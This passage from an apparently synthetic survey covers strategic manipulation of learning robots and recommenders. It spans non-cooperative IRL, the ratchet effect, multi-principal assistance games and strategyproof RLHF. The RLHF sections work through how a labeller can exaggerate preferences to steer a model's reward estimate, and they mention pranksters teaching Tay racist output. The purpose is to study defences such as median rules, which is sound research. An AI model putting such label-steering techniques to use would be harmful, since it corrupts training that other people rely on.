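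H must also act consistently with the false preferences. The user who claims that α is 0.9 has to stay away whenever adverts appear on more than 10% of visits. If the system tries 50%, she gets 0.2 by staying away, although a visit would give her 0.5 on average. Visiting even once at that level would show that her α is at most 0.5. Her losses therefore grow as the system experiments more often.

Gan and colleagues' menu depends on this consistency. It deters a type A poacher because he would have to keep attacking area 2. If he could return to area 1 once the agency had settled on its patrols, he would get almost 1 and the menu would fail. They leave this case to future work.

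In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026) measure how the damage grows with the amount of manipulation. A leader estimates a follower's type from noisy observations of his actions over T rounds. The follower knows the learning rule and can deviate from his best immediate response, but a budget limits the expected sum of his squared deviations. The leader's regret is how much higher its cost is than if it knew the follower's type and faced no manipulation.

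For the type that is worst for the leader, this regret grows in proportion to log T or the budget, whichever is larger, and never faster than T. The average regret per round therefore shrinks to zero if there is no manipulation, but not if the budget allows the follower the same amount of manipulation in every round. No learning rule based on past observations can improve on this rate, and a simple averaging rule that does not use the budget achieves it.

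The proof shows that accurate learning can give a follower a reason to imitate another type. Suppose the leader can accurately learn each of two similar types. A follower of one type can shift all his actions by a constant to produce the same observations as the other. The leader would then infer the wrong type, which the follower prefers for suitably chosen types. Correcting the estimate would not remove the leader's whole loss, because the distorted actions also harm the leader directly.

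That result describes the worst case. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) analyses the average case and finds that a leader can still do better by learning, even from a fully strategic follower.

A small amount of manipulation can help the leader if its learning rule is poor. In an example from Güçlü and colleagues, a rule that uses only the latest observation produces estimates averaging 0.462 times the true value, while the follower wants the leader's estimate to be three times the true value. With a small budget, he raises the average estimate to 0.476 times the true value and lowers the leader's regret per round from 0.1461 to 0.1457. With a budget about 33 times larger, his distorted actions hurt the leader more than the better estimate helps, and regret rises to 0.1546.

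## Repeated interaction: hiding preferences and steering the robot over time

A household robot acts for the same person repeatedly. In the standard assistance game θ stays fixed throughout, so R can use what it learns on the first evening on every later one. Whether this helps H depends on how R uses the knowledge. In the quadratic benchmark with b = 0.1, her total reward over 100 evenings is about 8.3 higher if R knows θ than if it knows nothing. In the paperclip game with the same bias, a human with θ = 0.46 does better if R knows only that θ is below 1/2. Over 100 rounds of that game, revealing θ exactly at the start lowers her total reward by 720.

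### A thief, a guard and a hidden preference

H has most reason to hide θ when R wants her to fail. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) models this extreme case as a contest between an attacker (H), who knows which parts of a computer network she wants to reach, and a defender (R), who doesn't. The game is set up like CIRL, except that the defender's reward is minus the attacker's and the two move simultaneously. Neither sees any rewards during play, so the defender learns about θ only from the attacker's actions.

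Their worked example has a thief who visits a museum or a gallery each night and a guard who watches one of the two. The museum is worth θ to the thief and the gallery 1 − θ, or half as much if the guard is there. Her θ is 2/3, so she prefers the museum. A guard who relies on old records that put θ at 1/3 watches the gallery on both nights, so she takes 2/3 from the museum each night, or 4/3 in total. A guard with no records tosses a coin on the first night and on the second watches whichever building she visited. If she goes to the museum both times, she expects 1/2 on the first night and 1/3 on the second, or 5/6 in total.

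The example supports learning during play over learning from old data, but the thief does better against this second guard by visiting the gallery first than by going straight to the museum. She expects only 1/4 from the gallery that night, but the guard then watches the gallery, and she takes the full 2/3 from the museum, for a total of 11/12.

A guard who expects such feints trusts the first visit less. Suppose both players know that θ is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. In equilibrium the thief chooses a building at random on the first night, whatever her θ, and goes to her favourite on the second, so the guard's belief stays at one half. He still has a 7/8 probability of returning to the building she visited, which leaves her indifferent between feinting and going straight to her favourite. Her total payoff is 7/8, compared with 5/6 for a thief who reveals her preference, because she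 loses 1/8 on the first night and gains 1/6 on the second.

### What each side has to track

The attacker needs to track only the state s and the defender's belief b about θ. She can update b by Bayes' rule because she knows her own strategy. If s′ and b′ are the next state and belief, the value of the game to her satisfies

v(s, b) = max over her rule, min over the defender's rule, of [expected reward now + γ · expected v(s′, b′)].

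Applying this equation repeatedly to any first guess brings the guess closer to the true value.

The defender cannot use the same equation, because he would need the attacker's strategy to calculate b′. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using a second game, the dual, in which the attacker chooses θ herself and receives a bonus ζ(θ) for her choice. The defender tracks s and the list of bonuses, one for each possible θ, and updates the list using only the action and the new state he observes. Earlier work on such games proved that his equilibrium strategy in the dual is also an equilibrium strategy in the original game.

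Beliefs and bonuses both vary continuously, so no algorithm can solve the equations at every point. The paper's method, non-cooperative point-based value iteration, solves a linear program at each point in a finite set, interpolates between the points and gradually adds new ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on randomly generated attack graphs with 6 to 10 nodes. Each node is a condition the attacker can bring about, such as control of a particular machine, and each edge is an exploit that succeeds with probability 0.8 unless the defender blocks it at that step. The attacker had one of ten possible values of θ. On average over 20 graphs of each size, she earned less against this defender than against one that inferred θ from past attacks and then treated it as known. But the second defender's estimate was usually wrong for the current attacker, and he never revised it. The experiment therefore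 shows that updating during play helps the defender, but it doesn't measure how much the attacker gained by deception.

With partly shared rewards, only H knows θ, and she can still work out R's belief from her own strategy, but the method for solving zero-sum games does not carry over. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the same payoff, and the defender's equilibrium strategy guarantees him that payoff whatever the attacker does, so he can find his strategy without knowing hers. When rewards partly agree, different equilibria can give different payoffs, and a robot that prepared for the worst case would treat someone who wants its help as an enemy.

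The attacker's value v is concave in the defender's belief, so on average she never gains when he learns something about θ. On a single night, the thief expects a payoff of 1/2 against a guard who knows nothing about her preference and 1/3 against one who knows it. In the quadratic benchmark, by contrast, H gains on average from whatever R learns.

### The ratchet effect

People also hide information from someone whose interests only partly conflict with theirs. Economists have studied this problem in central planning. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) describes a planner who revises a firm's incentive scheme after seeing how much it produces. Firms produce less than they otherwise would, because high output now leads to a more demanding scheme later. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Tirole and Laffont, 1988) studies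 a two-period version in which an agent knows his own ability but the principal sees only a measure of his performance, such as cost or profit.

A rehabilitation robot could face the same problem. Suppose R asks a patient to exercise once a week for two weeks and offers help with other chores in return. The effort of each session lowers the patient's payoff by 1 if she finds exercise easy and by 3 if she finds it hard. Both kinds of patient are equally common, and only the patient knows which kind she is. R gains 6 from each session and loses w when it gives her help worth w to her. If accepting and refusing are equally good for the patient, she accepts.

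In a single week, R's best offer is 3, because everyone exercises and R earns 3. If R offered 1, only the patients who find exercise easy would do it, and R would earn 2.5 on average.

Over two weeks, R could earn more if patients thought about only one week at a time. It would offer 1 in the first week to learn who finds exercise easy, then offer those patients 1 again and everyone else 3. It would earn an average of 2.5 in the first week and 4 in the second, or 6.5 in total.

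But a patient who finds exercise easy and thinks ahead will refuse the first offer. She loses nothing by refusing, and in the second week she gets 3 for a session she would have done for 1. If she values both weeks equally, R has to offer at least 3 in the first week for her to accept. Patients who find exercise hard will then accept too, so R learns nothing from the offer. Its best plan is to offer 3 in both weeks, which earns it 6.

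Now suppose she gives the second week only δ times the weight of the first. Refusing is then worth 2δ to her, so she accepts an offer of 1 + 2δ, which is too low for the others if δ is below 1. R's total from separating the two kinds of patient is 6.5 − δ, which is more than 6 only if δ is below 1/2.

R's inability to commit can also hurt it. Suppose 70% of patients find exercise easy and both weeks matter equally to them. If R could promise to offer 1 in both weeks whatever happened, these patients would all accept and R would earn 7. Without a binding promise, R would take a refusal as a sign that exercise is hard and raise its offer, so some of these patients would refuse the first offer. R's best plan is then to offer 3 in the first week and 1 in the second, for a total of 6.5.

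### Setting prices for a buyer who thinks ahead

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, study the same conflict over many rounds. In each of T rounds, a seller offers advertising space to the same buyer at a price between 0 and 1, which she accepts or rejects. Only the buyer knows what the space is worth to her. The seller announces his pricing algorithm in advance, and she chooses the best response to it.

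An ordinary no-regret algorithm fails here for the same reason as the one in the previous section. If the buyer rejects every price above 0.05, the algorithm settles at 0.05 and still has low regret. Amin and colleagues therefore define strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer.

They show that a seller can keep this regret low if the buyer discounts the future and the seller does not. A purchase in round t is worth γ^(t−1) times as much to the buyer as one in the first round. The sum of these weights over all T rounds is her horizon, T_γ, which is close to 1/(1 − γ) when T is large.

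When her value v is the same in every round, a simple algorithm works. The seller starts at a price of 1, multiplies it by β = √T/(1 + √T) after each rejection and leaves it alone after each acceptance. Once the buyer has started to accept, she has no reason to stop. She starts when waiting for one more price cut would cost her more than it saved, which happens when the price p satisfies

p ≤ v(1 − γ)/(1 − γβ).

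The table applies this rule to a buyer with v = 0.5 over 10,000 rounds. The best fixed price would earn the seller 5,000 from a truthful buyer.

| Buyer's discount factor γ | Horizon T_γ | Price she first accepts | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.498 | 4,948 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.456 | 4,520 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.251 | 2,473 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.046 | 443 |

When the game has more rounds, the algorithm makes smaller price cuts, so the buyer gains less from each rejection. With a million rounds, the buyer with γ = 0.99 accepts a price of about 0.455, and the seller earns 91% of what he would from a truthful buyer, compared with 49% with 10,000 rounds. In general, Amin and colleagues prove that the seller's regret grows no faster than T_γ√T.

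If the buyer's value varies randomly from round to round, the seller uses a different algorithm. It divides time into phases, each twice as long as the last, and begins each phase by trying every price a set number of times in a fixed order. For the rest of the phase, it offers the price that earned the most. The buyer has no reason to lie in these later rounds, because her answers no longer affect any price. She may lie during the trials, but each lie means missing a good purchase or making a bad one. Longer trials therefore improve the seller's estimate and increase the buyer's loss from lying.

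Amin and colleagues prove that no pricing algorithm can avoid the problem altogether, since every algorithm has regret of at least T_γ/12 for some buyer value v. Their proof reduces the series of sales to a single sale, in which the buyer states her value and receives the mix of prices and purchases that a buyer with that value would have ended up with in the series. She has no reason to lie, because she could have imitated any other buyer in the original game and chose not to. But the seller in such a sale always loses a fixed amount for some values, because he has to leave the buyer enough of the gain from the sale to keep her honest.

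If the buyer does not discount, T_γ equals T and the regret per round never shrinks to zero. The seller could still learn her values by choosing prices at random, because her answers would not affect later prices. But once he used what he learned to set prices, she would have a reason to mislead him.

*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) narrows the gap between these results. It shows that regret must grow at least as fast as √T for every algorithm in a broad family that only lowers prices. It also gives an algorithm that discourages the buyer from rejecting prices below her value and whose regret is within a factor of about log T of the lower bound.

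The seller's guarantees hold only if he is much more patient than the buyer. Amin and colleagues find this plausible for advertising, since an advert for a film is almost worthless long after the film's release. The assumption is less plausible for someone who expects to live with the same robot for years.

### Training an algorithm that seeks attention

The patient and the buyer hide their preferences because R would use them against them. A user of a recommender system may instead want the algorithm to know what she likes, but have to give something up to show it. In Shirali's model, her deliberate "system 2" can show it only by turning down the tempting item, because her impulsive "system 1" decides how long she stays once she has started.

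How much patience she needs depends partly on the other users. Suppose users like her always refuse the tempting item, while other users watch it for two minutes. Everyone watches the rewarding item for one minute, and the algorithm maximizes only the watch time from its next recommendation. If more than half of all users are like her, the tempting item averages less than one minute per user, so the algorithm recommends the rewarding item by default. She then loses nothing by committing to refuse the tempting item, because she never has to do so.

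If users like her are a minority, the algorithm starts with the tempting item. Let this item be worth r_a to her and the rewarding one r_b. Refusing then pays only if her effective horizon is longer than

r_b/(r_b − r_a).

She can shorten this horizon by using the button described earlier, which costs a little effort to click. If a click costs c and the tempting item holds her attention k times as long as the rewarding one, the horizon she needs falls to

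(r_b − r_a/k + c)/(r_b − r_a).

The table uses r_b = 1, k = 2 and c = 0.1.

| Value of the tempting item | Horizon needed without the button | Horizon needed with it | Loss per step if she never refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 6.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 12.5 | 0.05 |

The user has to plan furthest ahead when the two items are almost equally good, which is also when she loses least per step by accepting the tempting item. These small losses add up. With a tempting item worth 0.8, a patient user who refuses it once earns 99 over 100 steps, while one who always accepts it earns 80. Shirali proves that the total loss stays bounded if the user's horizon is above the threshold. Below it, the loss can keep growing for as long as she uses the platform.

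### Honest reports in exchange for compromise

If θ changes from round to round, repetition can make H report honestly even when reports don't directly affect payoffs. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, analyse an infinitely repeated cheap-talk game in which nature draws a new θ each round and both players learn afterwards whether the report was true. R can then threaten to ignore H forever if she lies.

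In the quadratic benchmark with b = 0.1, suppose that H reports truthfully and R plays its own favourite action, θ + 0.1. H could lie once to get exactly the action she wants, cutting her loss that round from 0.01 to zero. But R would then ignore her reports, and her loss would rise to 0.093 per round. This threat keeps her honest if her discount factor is above about 0.11.

This threat is weak because carrying it out also lowers R's payoff by 0.083 per round. After a lie, both players would prefer to forget it and start again, and H may lie because she expects this. Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore require equilibria to be weakly renegotiation-proof, meaning that the players never reach a point where both would do better by switching to what the same equilibrium prescribes after some other history. R must do at least as well when punishing H as it does in normal play.

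This rules out the arrangement that is best for R. If R loses nothing in normal play, it must also lose nothing while punishing her, so it would have to keep believing her and playing θ + b, and she could gain by lying again. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that R cannot get close to its best payoff, however patient the players are, if R has a different best action for each θ and there is some conflict of interest.

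R can get honest reports by compromising. In normal play, H tells the truth and R chooses an action between her favourite and its own. Because R already gives something up in normal play, it can punish H without losing more than it does by compromising. At b = 0.1, the harshest punishment R needs is to play its own favourite but never go below about 0.243, whatever H reports. R then loses about 0.001 per round, and H loses at least 0.0048 even if she tells the best lie she can.

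H also needs a way to punish R if it breaks the compromise. She can make her reports vague until R has played her favourite action for a while. But R could always use the same vague reports to do as well by its own standards as she does by hers, so R's loss is never larger than H's in an efficient arrangement of this kind.

| Arrangement at b = 0.1 | R's action | R's loss | H's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
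| R ignores H | 0.6 | 0.0833 | 0.0933 |
| One-shot reports | 0.45 or 0.95 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 |
| Honest reports, with a threat to ignore her for ever | θ + 0.1 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Compromise, best for R | θ + 0.069 | 0.0010 | 0.0048 |
| Compromise, best for H | θ + 0.050 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The compromises in the last two rows are the ends of the range, and very patient players can get as close to either as they like. Both players do far better than with one-shot reports, and H does better than she would if R observed θ and followed its own reward.

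Compromise works even when the players disagree too strongly for one-shot reports to convey any information. The smallest loss R can approach rises with b but never exceeds about 0.017, roughly a fifth of its loss without information.

These results require patient players, a θ that changes independently from round to round, and a way for R to find out afterwards what θ was. A robot that sets the thermostat each evening might come close to meeting these conditions if H's preferred temperature depends on what she did that day and she corrects the setting when it is wrong. In the standard assistance game, however, θ never changes and R never observes it. Once H honestly reports a lasting preference, R no longer needs her reports, so she can't punish it by withholding them. Like the patient who finds exercise easy, she has to decide before her first honest answer whether she wants R to know.

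## A robot that serves several people

Suppose Ann and Ben share a robot that controls the temperature of their home. On a scale from 0 to 1, Ann's ideal temperature is 0.4 and Ben's is 0.8, and each person's reward falls by the square of the distance from their ideal. A robot that maximises the sum of their rewards aims for the mean, 0.6. In the terms of the quadratic benchmark, its bias is 0.2 relative to Ann and −0.2 relative to Ben. The bias relative to Ann depends on Ben's ideal, which she may not know.

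Now let the robot ask both of them for a number between 0 and 1, believe the answers and play the mean.

| Ann reports | Ben reports | Robot plays | Ann's loss | Ben's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

If only Ann exaggerates, she gets exactly what she wants. But Ben's best response to her report of 0 is to report 1, and her best response to that is still 0, so they end up reporting the two extremes. Their total loss rises from 0.08 to 0.10, and Ann benefits only because her ideal is closer to the middle of the scale. The robot can infer only that one of them wants at most 0.5 and the other at least 0.5.

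### Gibbard's theorem and demonstrations

Fickinger, Zhuang and their co-authors wrote two papers in 2020 about multi-principal assistance games. In the version they study most closely, N people each have a private reward function, and each demonstrates one trajectory, a sequence of states and actions over T steps. The robot watches all the demonstrations and then produces its own trajectory, which should maximise the sum of the N rewards. For now, suppose the people care only about what the robot does afterwards.

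The designer would like a straightforward mechanism, in which each person has a dominant strategy, meaning a demonstration that is best whatever the others do. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, studied game forms, which are rules that turn people's actions into an outcome. He proved that if chance plays no role and people may have any preferences, a game form can guarantee everyone a dominant strategy only if one person dictates the outcome or only two outcomes are possible.

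Letting the rule use chance adds a few strategyproof options. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) showed that when people submit rankings, every strategyproof rule is a lottery over two kinds of simpler rule. Under a unilateral rule, only one person can affect the outcome, and a duple rule allows only two outcomes. If the rule must also never choose an option when everyone prefers the same alternative, it must be a lottery over dictators. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extended the analysis from rankings to strategies of any kind, so it can apply to demonstrations. A household robot could pick one resident at random and do as she demonstrates, or it could hold a majority vote between cooking and cleaning and never do anything else. Fickinger and colleagues consider such mechanisms unacceptable.

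Their application of the theorem is somewhat too broad, though. Suppose a robot serving three residents first turns the music on or off and then makes the lights bright or dim, following the majority each time. If each resident's reward is one amount for the music plus another for the lights, each does best to show her true preference on both, whatever the others do. This rule is neither unilateral nor duple, because all three residents have influence and four outcomes are possible. Gibbard's theorem excludes it because the theorem also covers people who want bright lights only when the music is off. In the multi-principal model, rewards are sums over steps, which can exclude such people. The theorem applies in full when the robot makes a single choice among three or more options.

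### Steering a pooled estimate

Even when a voting rule can be manipulated in principle, finding the right lie may take too much computation in practice. Fickinger and colleagues show that this difficulty offers little protection when a robot learns from pooled demonstrations.

Their robot uses maximum-entropy IRL. It combines all the demonstrations into one dataset and finds the reward weights that make the dataset most likely. At the solution, the robot's own expected feature totals (how often it visits each kind of place, say) equal the average of the feature totals in the demonstrations. Let φᵢ be the totals in person i's demonstration and φ* the totals she would like the robot to have. She therefore wants

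φᵢ = Nφ* − (the sum of everyone else's totals).

For Ann this is 2 × 0.4 − 0.8 = 0, the report she gave above. In a larger environment there may be no trajectory with exactly these totals, so she looks for the closest. She minimises the squared distance from her target by choosing how often to take each action in each state at each step, within the environment's rules. This is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which standard methods solve in polynomial time.

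She needs to know the other demonstrations to do this. The answer may also not be a true best response, because the closest feature totals may not give her the most reward. Fickinger and colleagues call it approximate in the earlier paper, where they tested it with two simulated humans on a 5 × 6 grid with three features and 40 steps. The strategic human had weights of 0.9, 1 and 0 on the features. When the other human cared only about the first feature, which she also valued, her honest trajectory was best for her. When the other cared only about the third, which was worthless to her, the solver found a different trajectory that earned her more reward. So a person with the same reward may be honest or strategic, depending on who else is teaching the robot.

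### Demonstrations that matter to the demonstrator

Their remedy is to learn from work that people care about for its own sake. As with the lying costs that one human faced earlier, a misleading demonstration then lowers the demonstrator's own reward. Person i now maximises

β · (her reward from her own demonstration) + (her expected reward from the robot's trajectory),

where β measures how much her own work matters relative to the robot's. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism collegial if people earn enough of their reward through their own actions.

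They illustrate the idea with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that pranksters taught to make racist comments within a day. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where an offensive message would have hurt its sender.

The main result, Proposition 2, is that if rewards are whole numbers between 0 and M, every mechanism is straightforward once β exceeds M. Any demonstration that earns less than the honest one earns at least 1 less, so lying lowers the person's payoff from the demonstration by at least β. Her gain from lying is at most the largest reward she could get from the robot's behaviour. But M is the maximum for a single step, and a robot that acts for T steps could earn her as much as TM.

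A bound of M is therefore too low for longer tasks. Suppose five people each do chores for ten steps, and the robot then spends ten steps on the chore that the most people did first, breaking ties at random. One of the five gets 2 per step from cooking, 1 from cleaning and 0 from gardening, so M is 2. Let β be 3. Two of the other four start with cleaning and two with gardening.

- If she cooks throughout, the tie stands and she expects 5 from the robot, for a total of 3 × 20 + 5 = 65.
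- If she cleans for one step and then cooks, the robot cleans, and her total is 3 × 19 + 10 = 67.

If the other four had all started with gardening, she would have done better to cook throughout. So even though β is above M, no single strategy is best for her in both cases. If β exceeded TM, which is 20 here, she would have no reason to give up any reward in the demonstration.

Proposition 3 covers rewards that are not whole numbers and requires β to exceed M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between someone's highest reward for a step and any lower one. Here too, the gap should be measured between whole trajectories rather than single steps. However large β is, a person can still choose among demonstrations that earn her the same reward, and on a grid with many equally good paths, she could use that choice to steer the robot.

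In the simulated grid, the strategic human became honest when β was above about 100, and the total reward from the robot's behaviour rose significantly. This threshold is weak evidence about the bound, because the program that computed her demonstration weighed her reward against a squared distance between feature totals rather than the reward she would get from the robot.

A high β is also hard to achieve with a useful robot. In the July paper, each person chooses among several options for T rounds before the robot chooses once. Plurality voting by demonstration becomes straightforward when T is above 20, if rewards are at most 1 and each person's best option beats the next best by at least 0.1. Each person then works for more than 20 rounds to guide a single choice by the robot. People usually want a robot to do most of the work, which makes β small.

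### How much a small weight helps

Demonstrations with a low β still reduce manipulation. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people who choose among three options by plurality vote, with ties broken at random. Each person's utilities for the options add up to 1. A person can gain by lying only if one of the others votes for her second choice and the other votes for her third. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average, while voting for her second choice makes that option win.

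Take someone with utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If her vote has no other consequences, she gets 0.4 by lying and 0.33 by being honest. If voting means carrying out the option herself and β is 1, she gets 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 by lying and 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 by being honest. Over all possible utilities, the share of people who would sometimes lie falls from 1/3 to 1/9. (The July paper gives 1/9 as the share that becomes honest, but a direct calculation agrees with the December version, in which 1/9 remains.)

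The same calculation for any β shows that a share 1/(3 + 6β) of possible utilities give a reason to lie. At β = 0.1, when the robot's choice matters ten times as much as the demonstration, the share is about 28%. At β = 10 it is 1.6%. The share never reaches zero, because some people are almost indifferent between their first and second choices and lose very little by demonstrating the second.

### What an honest demonstration leaves out

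Even when people demonstrate their preferences honestly, the robot may be unable to tell which option has the highest total value. Suppose two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The totals are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, so the robot should choose the middle option. But each person's honest demonstration shows only their favourite, so the robot sees only the first and third options. It would see the same demonstrations if the values were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), in which case the middle option would be worth nothing to either person.

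Fickinger and colleagues prove that this loss can persist. A robot that watches and then commits to an option has no regret when one person demonstrates without error. With several people, it can settle permanently on the wrong option, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Making demonstrations more consequential does not fix this and can make it worse, because a large β discourages teaching as well as steering. In the shared-reward paperclip game, H gave up a little reward to show that she was nearly indifferent. If her own two items had mattered much more to her, she would have made the ones she preferred.

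The 2020 papers therefore propose a mechanism that draws out each person's full ranking. In every round each person picks an option, and the robot carries it out only if she has not picked it before. People discount later rewards, so they start with their favourite and work down. An option someone picks in round t scores 1/t. The robot has a total probability of one half of stopping before the end and choosing at random. Otherwise it chooses each option with probability proportional to its score.

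For the two people above, the options score 1.33, 1 and 1.33, and the expected total is about 0.66. That is better than the 0.6 from choosing either person's favourite, but no better than choosing at random, which averages 0.67. Distortion is the ratio of the best possible total to the expected total the mechanism achieves. With m options, the worst-case distortion is O(√(m log m)), meaning that it grows no faster than √(m log m) times a constant. For 100 options, √(m log m) is about 21, so if the constant were 1, the robot might achieve only about 5% of the best total.

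This mechanism would keep people honest even if their demonstrations had no consequences. If everyone shows each option once, the scoring lottery is the same as drawing one person at random and choosing her t-th choice with probability proportional to 1/t. Only the person drawn affects the outcome, so the mechanism is a lottery over unilateral rules, which Gibbard's theorem permits. Nobody could gain by giving a false ranking, even with β = 0.

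### Feedback from many labellers

Developers of language models face the same problem when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers compare pairs of responses, an algorithm estimates a reward function from their choices, and further training makes the model produce responses with a high estimated reward. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k labellers who each label n pairs. Labeller i's reward is linear in known features of the response, with weights θᵢ. An honest labeller chooses according to her true weights, with some noise, while a strategic labeller chooses as if she had different weights.

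A labeller can exaggerate a preference even though she only picks one response from each pair, because the algorithm infers its strength from how consistently she picks the same response. Someone who values one response 0.4 more than another picks it about 60% of the time. If she instead picks it 98% of the time, the algorithm infers a difference of about 4.

An RLHF method is strategyproof if no labeller can raise her expected reward by labelling as if she had different weights, whatever the others do. It is ε-strategyproof if she can gain at most ε by doing so. Existing methods are not strategyproof, even in small examples. Suppose that two labellers have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model can give response a, with features (½, ½), or b, with features (¾, 0). If both label honestly, a method that maximises total reward chooses a, which is worth ½ to each of them. If the first labeller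 acts as if her weights were (1, −1), the method chooses b, which is worth ¾ to her and nothing to the other. A method that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller can be manipulated by the same kind of lie.

One labeller can do great harm this way. In a numerical version of their worst case, ten labellers each put a weight of 0.1 on accuracy, and an eleventh puts a weight of 1 on mentions of her favourite team. Response a scores 0.99 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. Response b scores 0 for accuracy, 0.1 for mentions of the team and 0.995 for ornate language, which nobody cares about. Summed over all the labellers, the true totals are 0.99 for a and 0.1 for b. If the eleventh labeller pretends to care only about ornate language, with a weight of 1, the reported totals are 0.99 for a and 0.995 for b, so the model gives b. She gains 0.1, while the others' total falls from 0.99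 to 0. The example works only if she can claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's.

In the worst case, preventing all such lies greatly reduces the total value people get from the robot's choice. Suppose ten people each have a favourite dish worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the rest, and all ten value one further dish at 0.99. The shared dish has a total value of 9.9, while each favourite has a total value of about 1. A robot that serves a randomly chosen person's favourite never serves the shared dish. A rule that chooses between two fixed dishes will usually leave it out if the menu is long. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this kind of example, together with Gibbard's theorem, to prove that no strategyproof RLHF method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best total for k people, even with unlimited data.

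### Why medians resist exaggeration

Gibbard's theorem assumes that people may have any preferences, but in many problems their preferences are more limited. Someone whose ideal temperature is 0.4 normally likes 0.5 better than 0.6, and 0.3 better than 0.2. Such preferences are single-peaked, meaning that they have one ideal point and options get worse the further they are from it in either direction.

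With an odd number of people, the robot can then play the median of the reported ideals, which, unlike the mean, does not shift with every exaggeration. If three people want and report 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the robot plays 0.4. The person who wants 0.8 changes nothing by reporting 1. She can move the median only by reporting less than 0.4, which moves it further from what she wants. Likewise, the person who wants 0.2 can move it only by reporting more than 0.4. The person in the middle already has her ideal.

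The argument fails when preferences aren't single-peaked. Suppose two people report 0.2 and 0.5, and a third likes 0.8 best, 0.2 next and 0.5 least. If she honestly reports 0.8, the robot plays 0.5, but if she reports 0.2, it plays 0.2, which she prefers.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out which rules are possible when people report only their peaks. Any rule that is efficient and strategyproof and treats everyone alike takes the median of the n reports and n − 1 numbers that the designer fixes in advance, called phantom voters. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) describes a version that spaces the phantoms evenly, at 1/n, 2/n and so on, to approximate the mean. If four people want 0 and one wants 1, the ordinary median is 0. Adding phantoms at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 moves the median to 0.2, which is also the mean of the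 five reports.

Ann and Ben need one phantom, at 0.5. The median of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.5, the same temperature they reached under the mean rule by exaggerating as far as they could. For any two people, this median matches the result of strategic reporting under the mean rule, but neither person has to work out what the other will say, and the robot learns both ideals. Ann and Ben still lose 0.02 more in total than if the robot had set the temperature to the mean of honest reports. According to *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021), evenly spaced phantoms give the best expected total of any strategyproof rule when losses are squared distances and ideals are uniformly distributed.

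Fickinger and colleagues reject this solution for robots because rewards in real tasks often have several peaks. For example, a person may be happy for the robot to pass on either side of her but not to stop in front of her.

### Medians in RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues use medians in an algorithm that they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). It has four steps.

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from her own labels.
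2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. Take the median weight on each feature separately, for every combination of weights within those margins.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The guarantee requires that the model can set each feature independently of the others. If its estimates are exact, it then sets a feature to its maximum when the median weight is positive and to its minimum when the median is negative. Only the sign matters, so each labeller in effect votes for more or less of every feature, and lying can only move the result away from what she wants. The independence assumption is demanding: it fails for a model that can't make its responses both shorter and more detailed, and for the choice between a and b above.

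Labels are noisy, so the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. The most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, provided that her n comparisons cover every policy the model might learn. Guarantees for this kind of learning usually require data only about the best policy, but broader coverage is needed here because a liar might push the model towards any policy.

With d features and k labellers who each label n pairs, the algorithm's shortfall from the best average reward is at most of the order of √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. Because of the second term, if the number of labellers doubles, each must label four times as many pairs to keep the estimation error the same.

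The first term shrinks as k grows only if the median of people's weights approaches their mean, which happens when the weights are spread symmetrically. Suppose 60% of labellers put a weight of 0.1 on a feature and 40% put −1 on it. However many people take part, the median is 0.1 and the mean is −0.34, so the model keeps maximising a feature that does more harm than good. The model chooses wrongly because the median ignores the strength of preferences, which is also what protects it from exaggeration.

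A newer paper, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), suggests that ordinary RLHF may already be harder to manipulate than these examples imply. It also assumes linear rewards, and it treats a model's work as many separate queries with two possible responses each. As with the music and the lights, people can vote honestly on each query if their total reward is the sum over queries. The paper proves that any such system of votes is strategyproof as long as extra support for a response never makes the model less likely to give it.

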